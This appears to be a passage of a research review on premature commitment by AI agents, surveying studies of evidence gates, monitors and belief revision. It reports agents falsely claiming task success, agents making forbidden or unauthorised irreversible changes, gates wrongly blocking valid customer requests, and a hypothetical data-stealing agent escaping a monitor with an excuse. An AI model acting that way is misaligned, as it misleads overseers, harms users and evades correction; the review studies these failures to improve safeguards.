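The conversations that lacked important details test something closer to premature commitment. The models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing suggested danger, and in 5% to 36% when the situation seemed urgent. A model could have asked the patient for the missing details, but the test ended with the model's first response, so it doesn't show how often the patient's reply would have changed the advice. A patient who has not yet acted on bad advice can also still write back and receive a correction.

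The label can also be applied too broadly. In an example Handler and colleagues use to illustrate the failure, a patient reported recurrent hand tremors, and Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice before recommending follow-up care. That may have been too much for the information available, but listing possible causes isn't settling on a diagnosis. Language models scored the open-ended answers, which Handler and colleagues list as a limitation of the study.

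### Success reports without progress

For an agent working in a physical space, declaring a task finished can itself be a commitment. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with household tasks in simulated homes, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agents saw only what a camera at their own position would show, and nothing told them whether an action had worked. Each agent was supposed to end the task by reporting the result, after which it could not look again or correct itself. The researchers checked each report against the true state of the simulation.

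GPT-5.4 ended 54% of its episodes with a false report, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object.

The study can't separate two possible explanations for the false reports. An agent may have misread the scene as showing a completed task. Or it may have reported success to leave a task it could not complete, in which case another look would not have changed the report. The false reports are errors, and they are commitments because they end the episode, but they are premature only if further observation would have changed them. An experimenter could test this by holding back the first report, making the agent look around for a few more steps, and asking again.

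In a second experiment, Chen, Fang and colleagues told the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. With this information, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, and its average episode grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8. Some of its early reports therefore depended on what it knew. But the share of tasks it completed and correctly reported rose by only 0.9 percentage points, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. GPT-5.4's rate of false reports fell by less than four points.

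Other agents had the opposite problem. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it used up its remaining steps without reporting success. It mostly kept moving around after the task was complete. A rule requiring every agent to wait longer before reporting would make this failure worse.

### When a seller controls the order of evidence

An agent that stops searching once it has seen enough is vulnerable to whoever controls what it sees first. *CAVEAT* tests this in simulated online shops where exactly one product best meets the buyer's request. Across five model families, agents bought that product in 78.6% of episodes when the shops presented products neutrally, but in only 17.3% when the shops used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and low-stock warnings. The products, prices and stock stayed the same, and none of the techniques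 involved false information.

Drip pricing delays a decisive fact. Search results show the price of a product's basic version, while the price of the version the buyer asked for appears only on the product's page. Suppose a buyer wants the cheapest laptop with 32 GB of memory. Laptop A is listed at $899 but costs $1,049 with that much memory. Laptop B is listed at $949 with the memory included. An agent that compares only the listed prices rules out B, although B is $100 cheaper.

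GPT-5.6-Terra-low made the 35 poor purchases mentioned earlier when drip pricing was the only technique in use. The stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, also set to low reasoning, made ten poor purchases in 60 episodes, compared with none when the technique was off. Of the experiments on early settling, this one comes closest to demonstrating premature commitment itself, because the purchase ended the episode, the decisive price was available beforehand, and using it correctly would have led to a different choice.

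The researchers also found 23 episodes, under various conditions, in which an agent discovered the best product and then ruled it out because it misread, forgot or misjudged a decisive fact. The most common mistake was confusing the listed price with the price the buyer would pay. Some of these are ordinary reading errors, since the agent may have had the right figure in front of it. But in 13 of the 19 combinations of model, task and condition where this happened, another run handled the fact correctly and succeeded, so the evidence was enough to support the right decision.

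A seller can also change how long an agent keeps looking. In one test, the researchers moved a single inferior product into a sponsored position near the top of the results. Before the move, agents visited its page in 45 of 60 episodes but never bought it. Afterwards, they visited it in all 60 and bought it in 48. In a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages, GPT-5.6-Sol with a high level of reasoning found the best product in 90% of neutral episodes, even though it was never on the first page. When the sales techniques were used, the agent stopped on the first page in all 50 episodes and never found the best product.

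*CAVEAT* distinguishes these shops from attackers, because a shop may be working as intended. But an attacker could use the same method deliberately. If an agent stops after finding a few acceptable options, the attacker only has to put such options first and leave the unfavourable facts a few clicks further on. Fact-checking would not expose this, because every statement can be true. The attacker who is cleared by Wald's test after four harmless steps exploits a similar weakness, since in both cases the order of the evidence determines when the system stops looking.

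One defence is to decide in advance which facts the agent must know before it can buy. *CAVEAT* tests a version in which the agent writes down the buyer's requirements before browsing and can use a tool to check whether missing or conflicting facts could still change the choice. With all eight techniques in use, the defence raised GPT-5.6-Terra-low's rate of best purchases from 11.7% to 66.7%. Similar advice in the prompt, without the written requirements or the tool, raised it only to 30%. In the large catalogue, GPT-5.6-Sol's rate rose from zero to 80% with both parts, 66.7% with the tool alone and 6.7% with the written requirements alone. The tool also led agents to search more widely before they used it, so the gain doesn't come only from resolving doubtful facts.

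## Experiments on evidence that arrives after the decision

Committing early matters less if an agent corrects itself when contrary evidence arrives. Mehta and Datta did not give their agents such evidence. In other experiments, researchers have let a language model answer, then given it new information and checked how it responded.

### Measuring a revision

In an ideal test, researchers record the system's decision and its confidence, then supply evidence of known strength and compare the new confidence with what Bayes' rule requires. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether a system that keeps its answer has given the new evidence too little weight or is right not to change, because weak evidence shouldn't overturn a well-founded answer.

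Suppose a model chooses between two answers and has confidence p in its choice. An adviser who is right with probability a then chooses the other answer. If the two make independent errors, the model's confidence in its first answer should become

p(1 − a) / [ p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a ].

If the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%. The model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy, a, is greater than the model's confidence, p.

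### The pull of a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) come close to this design in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked language models which of two figures was a city's latitude. They then gave the model advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was invented, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half "xx" replaced it. The model had only the text in front of it to go on, so hiding the answer had the same effect as making it forget, which experimenters can't do with a person who has just answered.

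Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When it received no advice, it never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was simply copying its earlier answer. They used a task that Gemma performed perfectly, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes presented a wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers and 8.8% of its real ones, so it was not just copying. It left about a quarter of the wrong answers in place, though in some of those trials the adviser had endorsed the error.

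Gemma no longer favored the visible answer when the researchers attributed it to another language model. It changed that answer in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. The evidence justifies the opposite pattern, because another model's answer is new information and Gemma's own is not. In a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that models' reported confidence depends more on whether they have committed to an answer than on whether the answer is right.

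### Too much weight on contradiction

The same models also made the opposite error. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, contrary advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required. Supporting advice changed it by only about 1.1 times the required amount.

The problem is clearest when the advice is weak. In a choice between two answers, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt included this information. Yet Gemma usually switched to the adviser's answer unless its own confidence was above 77%. If the adviser was right 60% of the time, Gemma should have switched only when its confidence was below 60%, but it usually switched below 92%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, it usually switched below 96%.

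The table shows how often four models switched after contrary advice, averaged over six levels of adviser accuracy. The second column estimates how often they should have switched, assuming each model's average confidence matches how often it is right.

| Model | Switches Bayes' rule requires (estimate) | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 85% | 39% |
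| Gemma 3 27B | 40% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 88% | 84% |
| o1-preview | 45% | 82% | 36% |

All four models switched nearly twice as often as they should have when the first answer was hidden. When it was visible, the two errors had opposite effects on the switching rate, and three of the models ended up near the correct rate or somewhat below it, though not necessarily by switching in the right cases. GPT-4o still switched far too often.

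Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to others, but they did not test this. These models all date from 2024 or 2025. The advice came with an exact accuracy figure, which evidence seldom does in practice.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In ordinary conversations, new evidence often consists of details that the user left out at first. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and school mathematics. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply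 his speed, his target and the melting rate, one at a time. Another language model played the user.

Splitting the instructions over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39% across 15 models, although a summary figure in the paper gives 35%. When the models received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Their best-case scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled.

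In the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 in conversations where they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 where they waited until the last fifth. All 15 models scored lower when they answered early. Laban and colleagues did not control when the models answered, so harder problems may account for part of the difference. But models that answered early also had more attempts, because a conversation continued until the model was right or the user had no more details to reveal.

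Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the effect of the earlier conversation. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user repeated every piece in one final message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one message with no earlier conversation. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding scores were 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. The final message contained everything the models needed, so the earlier conversation lowered their scores by about 14 and 18 points.

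That conversation included the models' own wrong answers, and there are signs that the models built on them. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew with each attempt, as if the models were adding to old assumptions instead of dropping them. The test can't show how much of the loss came from this and how much from having more text to read.

The models gave too little weight to some new information, especially information from the middle of the conversation. In a task where the user supplied documents over eight turns, 20% of the citations in the final summaries pointed to documents from the last turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns.

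### Newer models and other explanations

The newest models in that experiment date from spring 2025. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the experiment to systems that look up documents before answering. It reports that performance drops when a question arrives in pieces, both without lookup and with every lookup method tested, and that a highly capable model can lose its whole advantage. It also identifies a cause unrelated to keeping an early answer. Splitting a question changes what the search tool finds, so the model may never receive the right document.

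*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, reports a similar decline. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 47.3 by the second follow-up. But follow-up questions may be harder to answer, so this isn't a direct replication.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that the loss is real but attribute it instead to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them. They report that a method designed to close this gap reduces the loss considerably. If they are right, some models that seem to ignore later details have misunderstood what the user was asking for.

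### When one reply settles the question

In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) examined errors that Qwen3-32B made without misleading advice. The model saw a small table of candidates and had to name the only one that qualified, or report that the table did not establish an answer. One relevant entry was always missing. Bronder told the model that a missing entry meant unknown, not false, and let it look up the entry with a single tool call.

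In one case, a candidate needed "yes" in three fields. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and her third entry was missing. The model reasoned that Emma could not be confirmed, excluded her and declared Lucas the established answer without looking up the missing entry. It made unsupported claims of this kind in 33 of 512 responses.

Bronder then returned to the point where the model had made each claim and continued the conversation in three ways, with replies that differed by only one character.

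| Reply to the model | Claims withdrawn | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| The missing entry contradicts the claim | 33 | 0 |
| The missing entry supports the claim | 0 | 33 |
| The lookup returns no value | 0 | 33 |

The model therefore erred by not looking for the evidence, which it used correctly once it had it. The empty reply also gave it a second look at the same evidence, but that was not enough for it to detect that the claim had no support.

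This suggests an easy fix, at least for these tasks. In a separate set of 64 cases, a program compared each answer with the visible table and looked up the missing entry whenever the model had made an unsupported claim. The program found 21 such claims. The model corrected all 10 that were wrong and kept the 11 that had been right by luck.

The result is narrow. Each informative reply settled the question, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would weigh partial evidence correctly. Bronder worked alone with artificial tasks and has not released the data. In the same test, Google's Gemma 4 looked up the missing entry in all 512 responses, leaving no errors to correct. Qwen3-32B made errors on 31 problems, but on 29 of them it erred in only one of two attempts.

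### Judging evidence without acting on it

Some agents have the opposite problem and carry on long after the evidence suggests they should stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool, a limit of eight actions and questions that required two facts. In some runs the tool failed from the start and returned only paragraphs about other subjects. The researchers asked the agents whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not influence the run.

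All seven agents judged 97% to 100% of the failed tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right.

Some persistence is reasonable, because a search tool may recover and the basic prompt did not mention the limit on actions. But the three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered after five useless results, and at most 7% of the time when they kept searching. The evidence also did not seem to affect when these models stopped. Each additional useless result should have raised their chance of answering, but it lowered that chance by one or two percentage points.

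Changing the prompt or settings could make a model that had stopped too late stop too early. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B that it could answer from memory, it answered before seeing any genuine result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions with a failed tool. With its reasoning mode switched on, it did so on 97%, but it also answered before seeing any genuine result on 47% of the questions where the tool recovered after two failures.

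Taking the decision of when to stop away from the agent worked. When the program running Claude Haiku 4.5 required an answer after five useless results in a row, the agent's average success rate across six conditions rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. The failures were simulated, and tools that recovered did so within three attempts, which suits a limit of five. A tool that recovers later would need a different limit.

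### Changes of mind in people

People can reverse a decision after they have begun to act on it. In 2009, Resulaj and colleagues showed people a cloud of moving dots and asked them to indicate its direction by pushing a handle towards one of two targets about 20 cm away. The dots disappeared once the hand began to move. According to the review *Metacognition in human decision-making*, people sometimes set off towards one target and then veered towards the other, and these changes corrected mistakes more often than they caused them.

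People can change their minds after a decision without seeing anything new, because they are still processing what they saw before it. Burk, Ingram and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making*, explain that delays in sensing and movement planning leave the last moments of evidence unprocessed until the movement has begun. Delayed processing can't explain every reversal. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found that people also changed their minds without further evidence, mostly after a slow first response.

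In *An initial ‘snapshot’ of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed*, people changed their initial answer in about 24% of trials, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 80%. Late corrections could also make a monitor more accurate if a slower check is still running when the alarm sounds. If shutting down the agent takes ten seconds and the check finishes in five, its result can still cancel the shutdown.

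### Ignored evidence and excessive deference

Only Kumaran and colleagues measure both underreaction and overreaction to later evidence against Bayes' rule. Models that can see their first answer become more confident in it and discount contrary evidence. They also react too strongly to contradiction, especially when that answer is hidden. Laban and colleagues found that some performance loss remained after a final reminder, but this is weaker evidence that models ignore corrections, because the earlier conversation may have interfered in other ways. In the experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, agents recognised the evidence but did not act on it. Bronder's model avoided both errors, responding to a decisive reply without giving way to an empty one.

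A monitor that only becomes more willing to change its verdict may therefore exchange one error for the other. Suppose a monitor is 90% sure that an agent is stealing data, and the agent replies that the transfer is part of a planned migration. If that reply deserves as much weight as an adviser who is right 60% of the time, the monitor's confidence should fall only to 86%. But if the monitor responded as Gemma 3 12B did with its first answer hidden, it would drop the alarm more often than not, and an agent that was stealing data could escape by offering an excuse. Developers who build systems to retract commitments need to test them with weak excuses as well as decisive proof.

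## Tests of systems that delay or undo commitments

When Mehta and Datta instructed an agent to commit, it became steadier but no more accurate. Other researchers have instead built systems that delay an action until more evidence arrives, withdraw a decision when new evidence contradicts it, or hand the decision over. A delay helps only if it brings evidence that can change the decision, so a useful test has to show what the agent did with the extra time.

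### Holding an edit until the agent has looked

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* describes ECLoop, a program that sits between a coding agent and the software it is repairing. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and an outline of the code, then lists what the agent should examine before each kind of edit and before submitting its repair. ECLoop drops any item it cannot tie to actual code. An ordinary program, not a language model, checks the remaining items against the log of the agent's commands, so the agent can't satisfy an item just by claiming to have examined the code.

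Suppose the agent gets a bug report that an app prints dates in the wrong order. The agent finds the function that formats dates and proposes to change it. ECLoop looks up the other functions that use it, finds one the agent has not opened, holds the edit and names that function. The agent opens it, sees that it relies on the old order, and changes its plan.

ECLoop can hold an edit to the same target up to three times. It then lets the edit through and records which items were still missing. Any deferral needs a deadline and a default action, and this rule provides both. Letting the edit through is a reasonable default for code that a programmer can restore, but would be a poor one for a bank transfer.

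The researchers tested ECLoop on the 500 real bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with tests the agent cannot see. They ran two language models, each in two agent programs.

| Model and agent program | Bugs fixed without ECLoop | Bugs fixed with ECLoop | Newly fixed | Newly failed | Change in text processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, mini-swe-agent | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
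| MiniMax-M2.5, mini-swe-agent | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Codex CLI | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Codex CLI | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

All four gains are statistically significant. The agents also processed less text, so the gains did not come from working longer. Asking a model to review and revise its finished repair up to three times lowered the success rate by 1.4 percentage points with GPT-5-mini and 1.8 with MiniMax-M2.5.

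The researchers attribute the new failures with mini-swe-agent to edits that ECLoop released after three holds. That can't be the full explanation, because the same agent fixed those bugs without ECLoop, when none of its edits were held. Each agent attempted each bug only once, and language models' output varies from run to run, so some of the new failures and new fixes are probably due to chance.

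The study counts repaired bugs, not premature commitments, so it doesn't show how many of the held edits were wrong. ECLoop can confirm that an agent opened the relevant code, but not that the agent understood it. The list also depends on the bug report, so it may omit the check that matters if the report is vague.

### Acting only if every plausible world is safe

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) deals with agents that act on stored memories, which may be outdated, contradictory or planted by an attacker. Its controller lists possible versions of the facts that matter for safety, called "worlds", and permits an action only if that action is safe in every world that remains plausible.

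In the paper's worked example, an agent has to delete temporary files and send a completion note. According to its memory, the folder is disposable and the recipient's address is approved. In the first of three possible cases, both memories are still correct. In the second, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it would be unsafe. In the third, the address is out of date or an attacker planted it, so sending the note would be unsafe.

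While all three worlds remain plausible, the controller permits neither action. It looks for a low-risk check that could rule out one of the worlds blocking an action. Finding out who owns the folder could settle whether to allow the deletion, and looking up the address could do the same for the note. If no check is worth making, the controller waits, asks for approval or abandons the action.

The guarantee depends on how the controller decides which worlds are plausible. It scores each world by how badly that world fits the evidence and keeps those that score at or below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, Akewar and Ranjan took 2,000 practice cases in which they knew the true world and sorted the scores of those true worlds. For a risk limit of 5%, the cut-off is the 1,901st smallest score. In a new case of the same kind, the controller has at least a 95% chance of keeping the true world. Because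 it takes only actions that are safe in every remaining world, it can act unsafely only when it has discarded the true one, which happens in at most 5% of cases.

This argument rests on several assumptions:

- New cases resemble the practice cases. A new tool or a new kind of attack could break this assumption.
- The controller's initial list of worlds includes the true one.
- The rules that define which actions are safe in each world are correct.
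- The checks do not wrongly rule out the true world.
- The agent commits only once. If it makes 20 commitments, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe action is 64%.

When Akewar and Ranjan left the true world out of the initial list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, and the controller never declined to act. An action could appear safe in every world on the list, so the controller had no sign that anything was wrong. Better calibration can't fix this, because the cut-off applies only to worlds on the list.

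The main test used simulated cases with three to six worlds each, and the true world was always on the list.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Check one plausible world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| SafeCommit with up to one check | 2.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
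| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from checking anything at all. With one check each, SafeCommit and the random method completed almost the same share of tasks, but SafeCommit declined to act in 2.4% of cases, while the random method always acted and was wrong about twice as often. A second check allowed SafeCommit to finish the tasks it had declined.

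The 5% limit applies to unsafe actions as a share of all cases, not as a share of the actions the controller permits. Without checks, SafeCommit acted in only 47.2% of cases, so about 5.3% of the actions it permitted were unsafe. The simulation also favored the method, because every check gave a correct answer and the safety rules were right by design. It used no language model. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, but not how often a real agent would include the true world among the possibilities it considers.

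### Withdrawing a claim and what depends on it

*DeepRewind* adds both a gate and a way back to agents that write research reports. It keeps a map of the agent's sources, evidence, claims, competing hypotheses, plans and draft text, with links showing which items depend on which. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how the map would change. DeepRewind uses the result to calculate how hard the commitment would be to reverse:

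irreversibility = (κ + λ + γ) / 3

risk = irreversibility × (1 − TC)

Every term lies between 0 and 1:

- κ (narrowing) is how much the commitment would reduce the uncertainty between competing hypotheses.
- λ (information loss) is the share of the evidence on the claim, weighted by reliability, that contradicts it.
- γ (recovery cost) reflects how many later items the agent would have to withdraw or rewrite. Each adds 0.15, up to the maximum of 1.
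- TC (trigger coverage) is the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction. A high value lowers the risk, because the agent would probably discover its mistake.

DeepRewind accepts the commitment if the risk is at most 0.35. It always holds contested claims, which have substantial evidence on both sides and belief between 40% and 60%.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent considers whether renewables with storage or new nuclear power would better support net-zero electricity grids by 2050. It gives a 62% probability to the view that renewables with storage should be the default, and 38% to the view that a mix including nuclear would be more robust. It is about to make the first view its main conclusion.

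Suppose that accepting the claim would remove all doubt between the two views, that 30% of the evidence contradicts the claim, and that five later items would depend on it. Then κ is 0.96, λ is 0.30, γ is 0.75 and the irreversibility is 0.67. If TC is 0.4, the risk is 0.40 and DeepRewind holds the claim. If TC is 0.5, the default when GPT-4o gives no estimate, the risk is 0.34 and DeepRewind accepts the claim. A small difference in the TC estimate can therefore change the decision, and the researchers did not test how accurate these estimates are.

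In the paper's example, DeepRewind puts the claim on hold and the agent searches for evidence on extreme weather and long-duration storage. If the agent had already accepted the claim, DeepRewind would roll it back if a sufficiently strong and reliable contradiction lowered belief in it below 50%. It would withdraw the conclusion and mark the draft text based on it as out of date, but keep the sources, the rival view and any finding with independent support.

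The researchers tested four language models on two sets of 100 research tasks. On average, the share of findings in the reference answers that the reports recovered rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the share of reported findings that were correct rose by 3.1 points. The table shows what each part contributed with GPT-4o on one of the sets, except for the last column, which covers both sets.

| Version | Reference findings recovered | Accepted commitments later contradicted |
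|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Holding only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Holding and rollback | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Holding claims produced most of the improvement. Rollback alone hardly changes the last column because a commitment counts as premature even if the agent later withdraws it. That measure also counts only contradictions that the agent finds during the same run, so an agent that stopped looking after each decision would score well. The results for recovered findings are better evidence. They show a smaller benefit, and even the full system missed about four in five findings.

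DeepRewind helped most when the agent started with an implausible hypothesis. When the researchers gave the agent the least plausible of five opening hypotheses, later evidence contradicted 46.4% of its commitments without DeepRewind and 20.2% with it. DeepRewind increased running time by 14%. The researchers chose the best-performing of a few settings, so the results may overstate its benefit.

Rollback changes only the agent's notes, plans and draft. If the agent has emailed the report to a client, withdrawing a claim doesn't recall the email or cancel a contract the client signed after reading it. Rollback also can't make a leaked password secret again or restore a deleted file that had no backup. The agent can send a correction or request a refund, but these are new actions that may fail or come too late. Rollback can also leave a mistaken passage in the notes if nobody recorded that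 the passage depended on the withdrawn claim.

### Handing control back

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built SURE-Act, a controller that can override an agent's next move. It chooses among asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. The agent then works out the details of that move.

To train it, they saved 1,036 decision points from simulated tasks. From each point, they tried every permitted kind of action, then let the original agent finish the task. The 3,115 outcomes include the results of choices the agent would not have made, which ordinary records lack. But each outcome reflects a single override, so the data show little about the effect of several in a row.

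SURE-Act therefore has a handover rule. If the controller picks the same kind of action three times in a row, it stops intervening before the agent carries out the third, and the original agent, rather than a person, finishes the task alone. The researchers fixed the number at three in advance, then tested other values on tasks from the development pool and on new families of tasks. The table gives the change in the benchmark score, in points out of 100.

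| Identical choices before handover | Moves overridden, development pool | Change in score | Moves overridden, new families | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | +3.76 | 9.6% | +3.55 |
| 3 | 19.2% | +3.58 | 20.1% | +2.25 |
| 4 | 30.8% | +3.53 | 31.6% | +0.44 |
| 5 | 43.9% | +1.19 | 41.8% | −0.72 |

A limit of one would mean never intervening, so the best result came from the lightest intervention the rule allows. In a separate comparison with no handover, the controller overrode 92.7% of moves and lowered the score by 7.07 points.

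SURE-Act's benefit may come more from intervening briefly than from choosing well. Liu and colleagues could not show that it did better than a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often. The controller also hardly ever asked the user. In each of 24 pairs of test cases, a search would find a missing fact in one case, but only the user knew it in the other. The controller favored searching every time, so it got none of the pairs right.

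Critical errors, in which the agent takes an irreversible action without the required authorisation, became more common in every evaluation of the handover rule for which the researchers report them. The researchers therefore describe their result as one about competence, not safety. The handover is also itself a commitment, because once the controller has stepped aside, it doesn't respond to anything later in the task, including a step that can't be undone.

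### Gates that blocked valid requests

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* provides the strongest evidence against relying on gates. Without gates, its simulated customer-service agents changed a database when they should have left it alone in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). All but two of these episodes were airline tasks, possibly because the airline's policy requires more refusals.

The study classifies all 60 cases as premature commitments. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation without first confirming that it met the conditions for cancelling, which is premature in the ordinary sense. Others may be misreadings of the policy, which more evidence would not have corrected.

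The study tested gates of increasing strength. Each used a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check a proposed change against the policy and a summary of the conversation. The weakest gate only recorded the problems the model found. A stronger one returned them to the agent, which could revise the change up to twice, and then let the change through even if it still failed the check. The strongest blocked a change that still failed and ended the episode.

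Even the strongest gate made little difference to the number of forbidden changes. In matched runs, 21 occurred only without gates and 15 only with them, so the total fell from 60 to 54. The study's other counts imply that, with gates, the agents also missed 36 more changes they should have made. None of the effects tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the gates may have had no real effect.

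In two episodes, the researcher traced wrongful rejections to the digest. It contained the latest 20 messages, each cut after 800 characters, and shrank to eight messages if the total exceeded 6,000 characters. In one retail episode, a customer asked for a permitted change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of the record, so the checking model never saw it. The model rejected the change five times, and the gate ended the episode. In the other episode, the part of the conversation that confirmed the customer's identity was no longer in the digest. After three rejections, the agent gave up on a valid cancellation and return.

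About 59% of the retail records were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% of the airline records. The study did not repair the digest and rerun the test, so it is unknown how much of the harm came from this fault. The fault also doesn't readily explain why the gate allowed forbidden changes. A weak checking model is another possible cause.

The same model judged finished episodes poorly. Both it and the larger GPT-4.1 approved nearly all of the 11 changes that human reviewers had confirmed were forbidden, even when the models had the policy and the complete transcripts.

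The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger reasoning model, a stricter judge but no better at telling correct episodes from incorrect ones. It passed six of the 11 without the policy and none with it, but the number it failed among the 55 episodes that the reviewers considered correct in every respect rose from 11 to 40.

A simple rule did better on these cases. It flags an episode if the agent made a change the task didn't call for, or didn't make one the task did call for. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly flagged only two of the 55 correct episodes. The perfect score partly reflects how the 11 were defined, since each had to contain an unexpected change, which is what the rule detects. The rule caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the reviewers found any fault with the decision to make or withhold a change. In most of those it missed, the agent made a change that the task called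 for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. The rule also works only if someone has specified in advance whether each task calls for a change.

### Better outcomes or only later action

Without checks, SafeCommit only postponed commitments. It nearly eliminated unsafe actions but completed fewer tasks than an agent that acted immediately on its best guess. When it could make even one check, the controller improved both safety and task completion.

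ECLoop improved outcomes, and a smaller test suggests that both the holds and the guidance contributed. On 100 of the bugs with GPT-5-mini, the complete system fixed 68. It fixed 58 without the holds, although the agent could still see which evidence was missing, and 63 with the holds but without that guidance. The five-bug difference could easily be chance, but the ten-bug difference gives some support to enforcing the list of missing evidence instead of only displaying it.

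DeepRewind also improved outcomes modestly, with the same search limits as the original agent. SURE-Act raised task scores mainly by limiting its own interference, but it also increased unauthorised irreversible actions, which makes it a poor remedy for premature commitment. The customer-service gates neither clearly improved outcomes nor gave the agents useful time to gather evidence.

ECLoop and the customer-service gates both return objections to the agent, but differ in whether the agent can answer them. ECLoop requires something the agent can do, such as opening a named function, and then finds the result in the log. In the blocked retail order, the agent already had the fact that the gate required. Looking it up again would have returned the same record, cut off at the same character, so waiting could not have resolved the objection. Developers can check for this fault by running a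 gate on recorded episodes in which the action was correct and counting how often it rejects the action for lack of evidence that the full record contains.

None of these tests measured harm that continues while an action is on hold. The agents worked on benchmark code, research reports and simulated services, where waiting did not let a data theft continue or leave a patient untreated. A gate that improves results in these tests could still do damage where delay is dangerous.

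## Monitors in use: clinical trials stopped early and three automated alarms

In a clinical trial, waiting for more evidence can harm patients. Researchers give some patients a new treatment and others, the control group, a placebo or the usual treatment. If the new treatment works, every extra month leaves the control group without it. Many large trials therefore have a committee that reviews the results at set points and can recommend stopping early. When a trial stops early because the treatment works, doctors usually offer it to the control group. This ends the comparison, so the later evidence never exists, as with the shutdown of an AI agent. Trials have used formal stopping rules since the 1970s, so they provide the longest record of how such rules work in practice.

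### Five looks at the same data

Suppose a treatment has no effect and researchers test their results at the 5% level. A single look at the data has a 5% chance of a false positive. If they take five equally spaced looks and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to 8.3% by the second look, then to 10.7%, 12.6% and 14.2%. Each look adds less than the one before because a larger share of its data was included in the previous look, reaching four-fifths at the fifth look.

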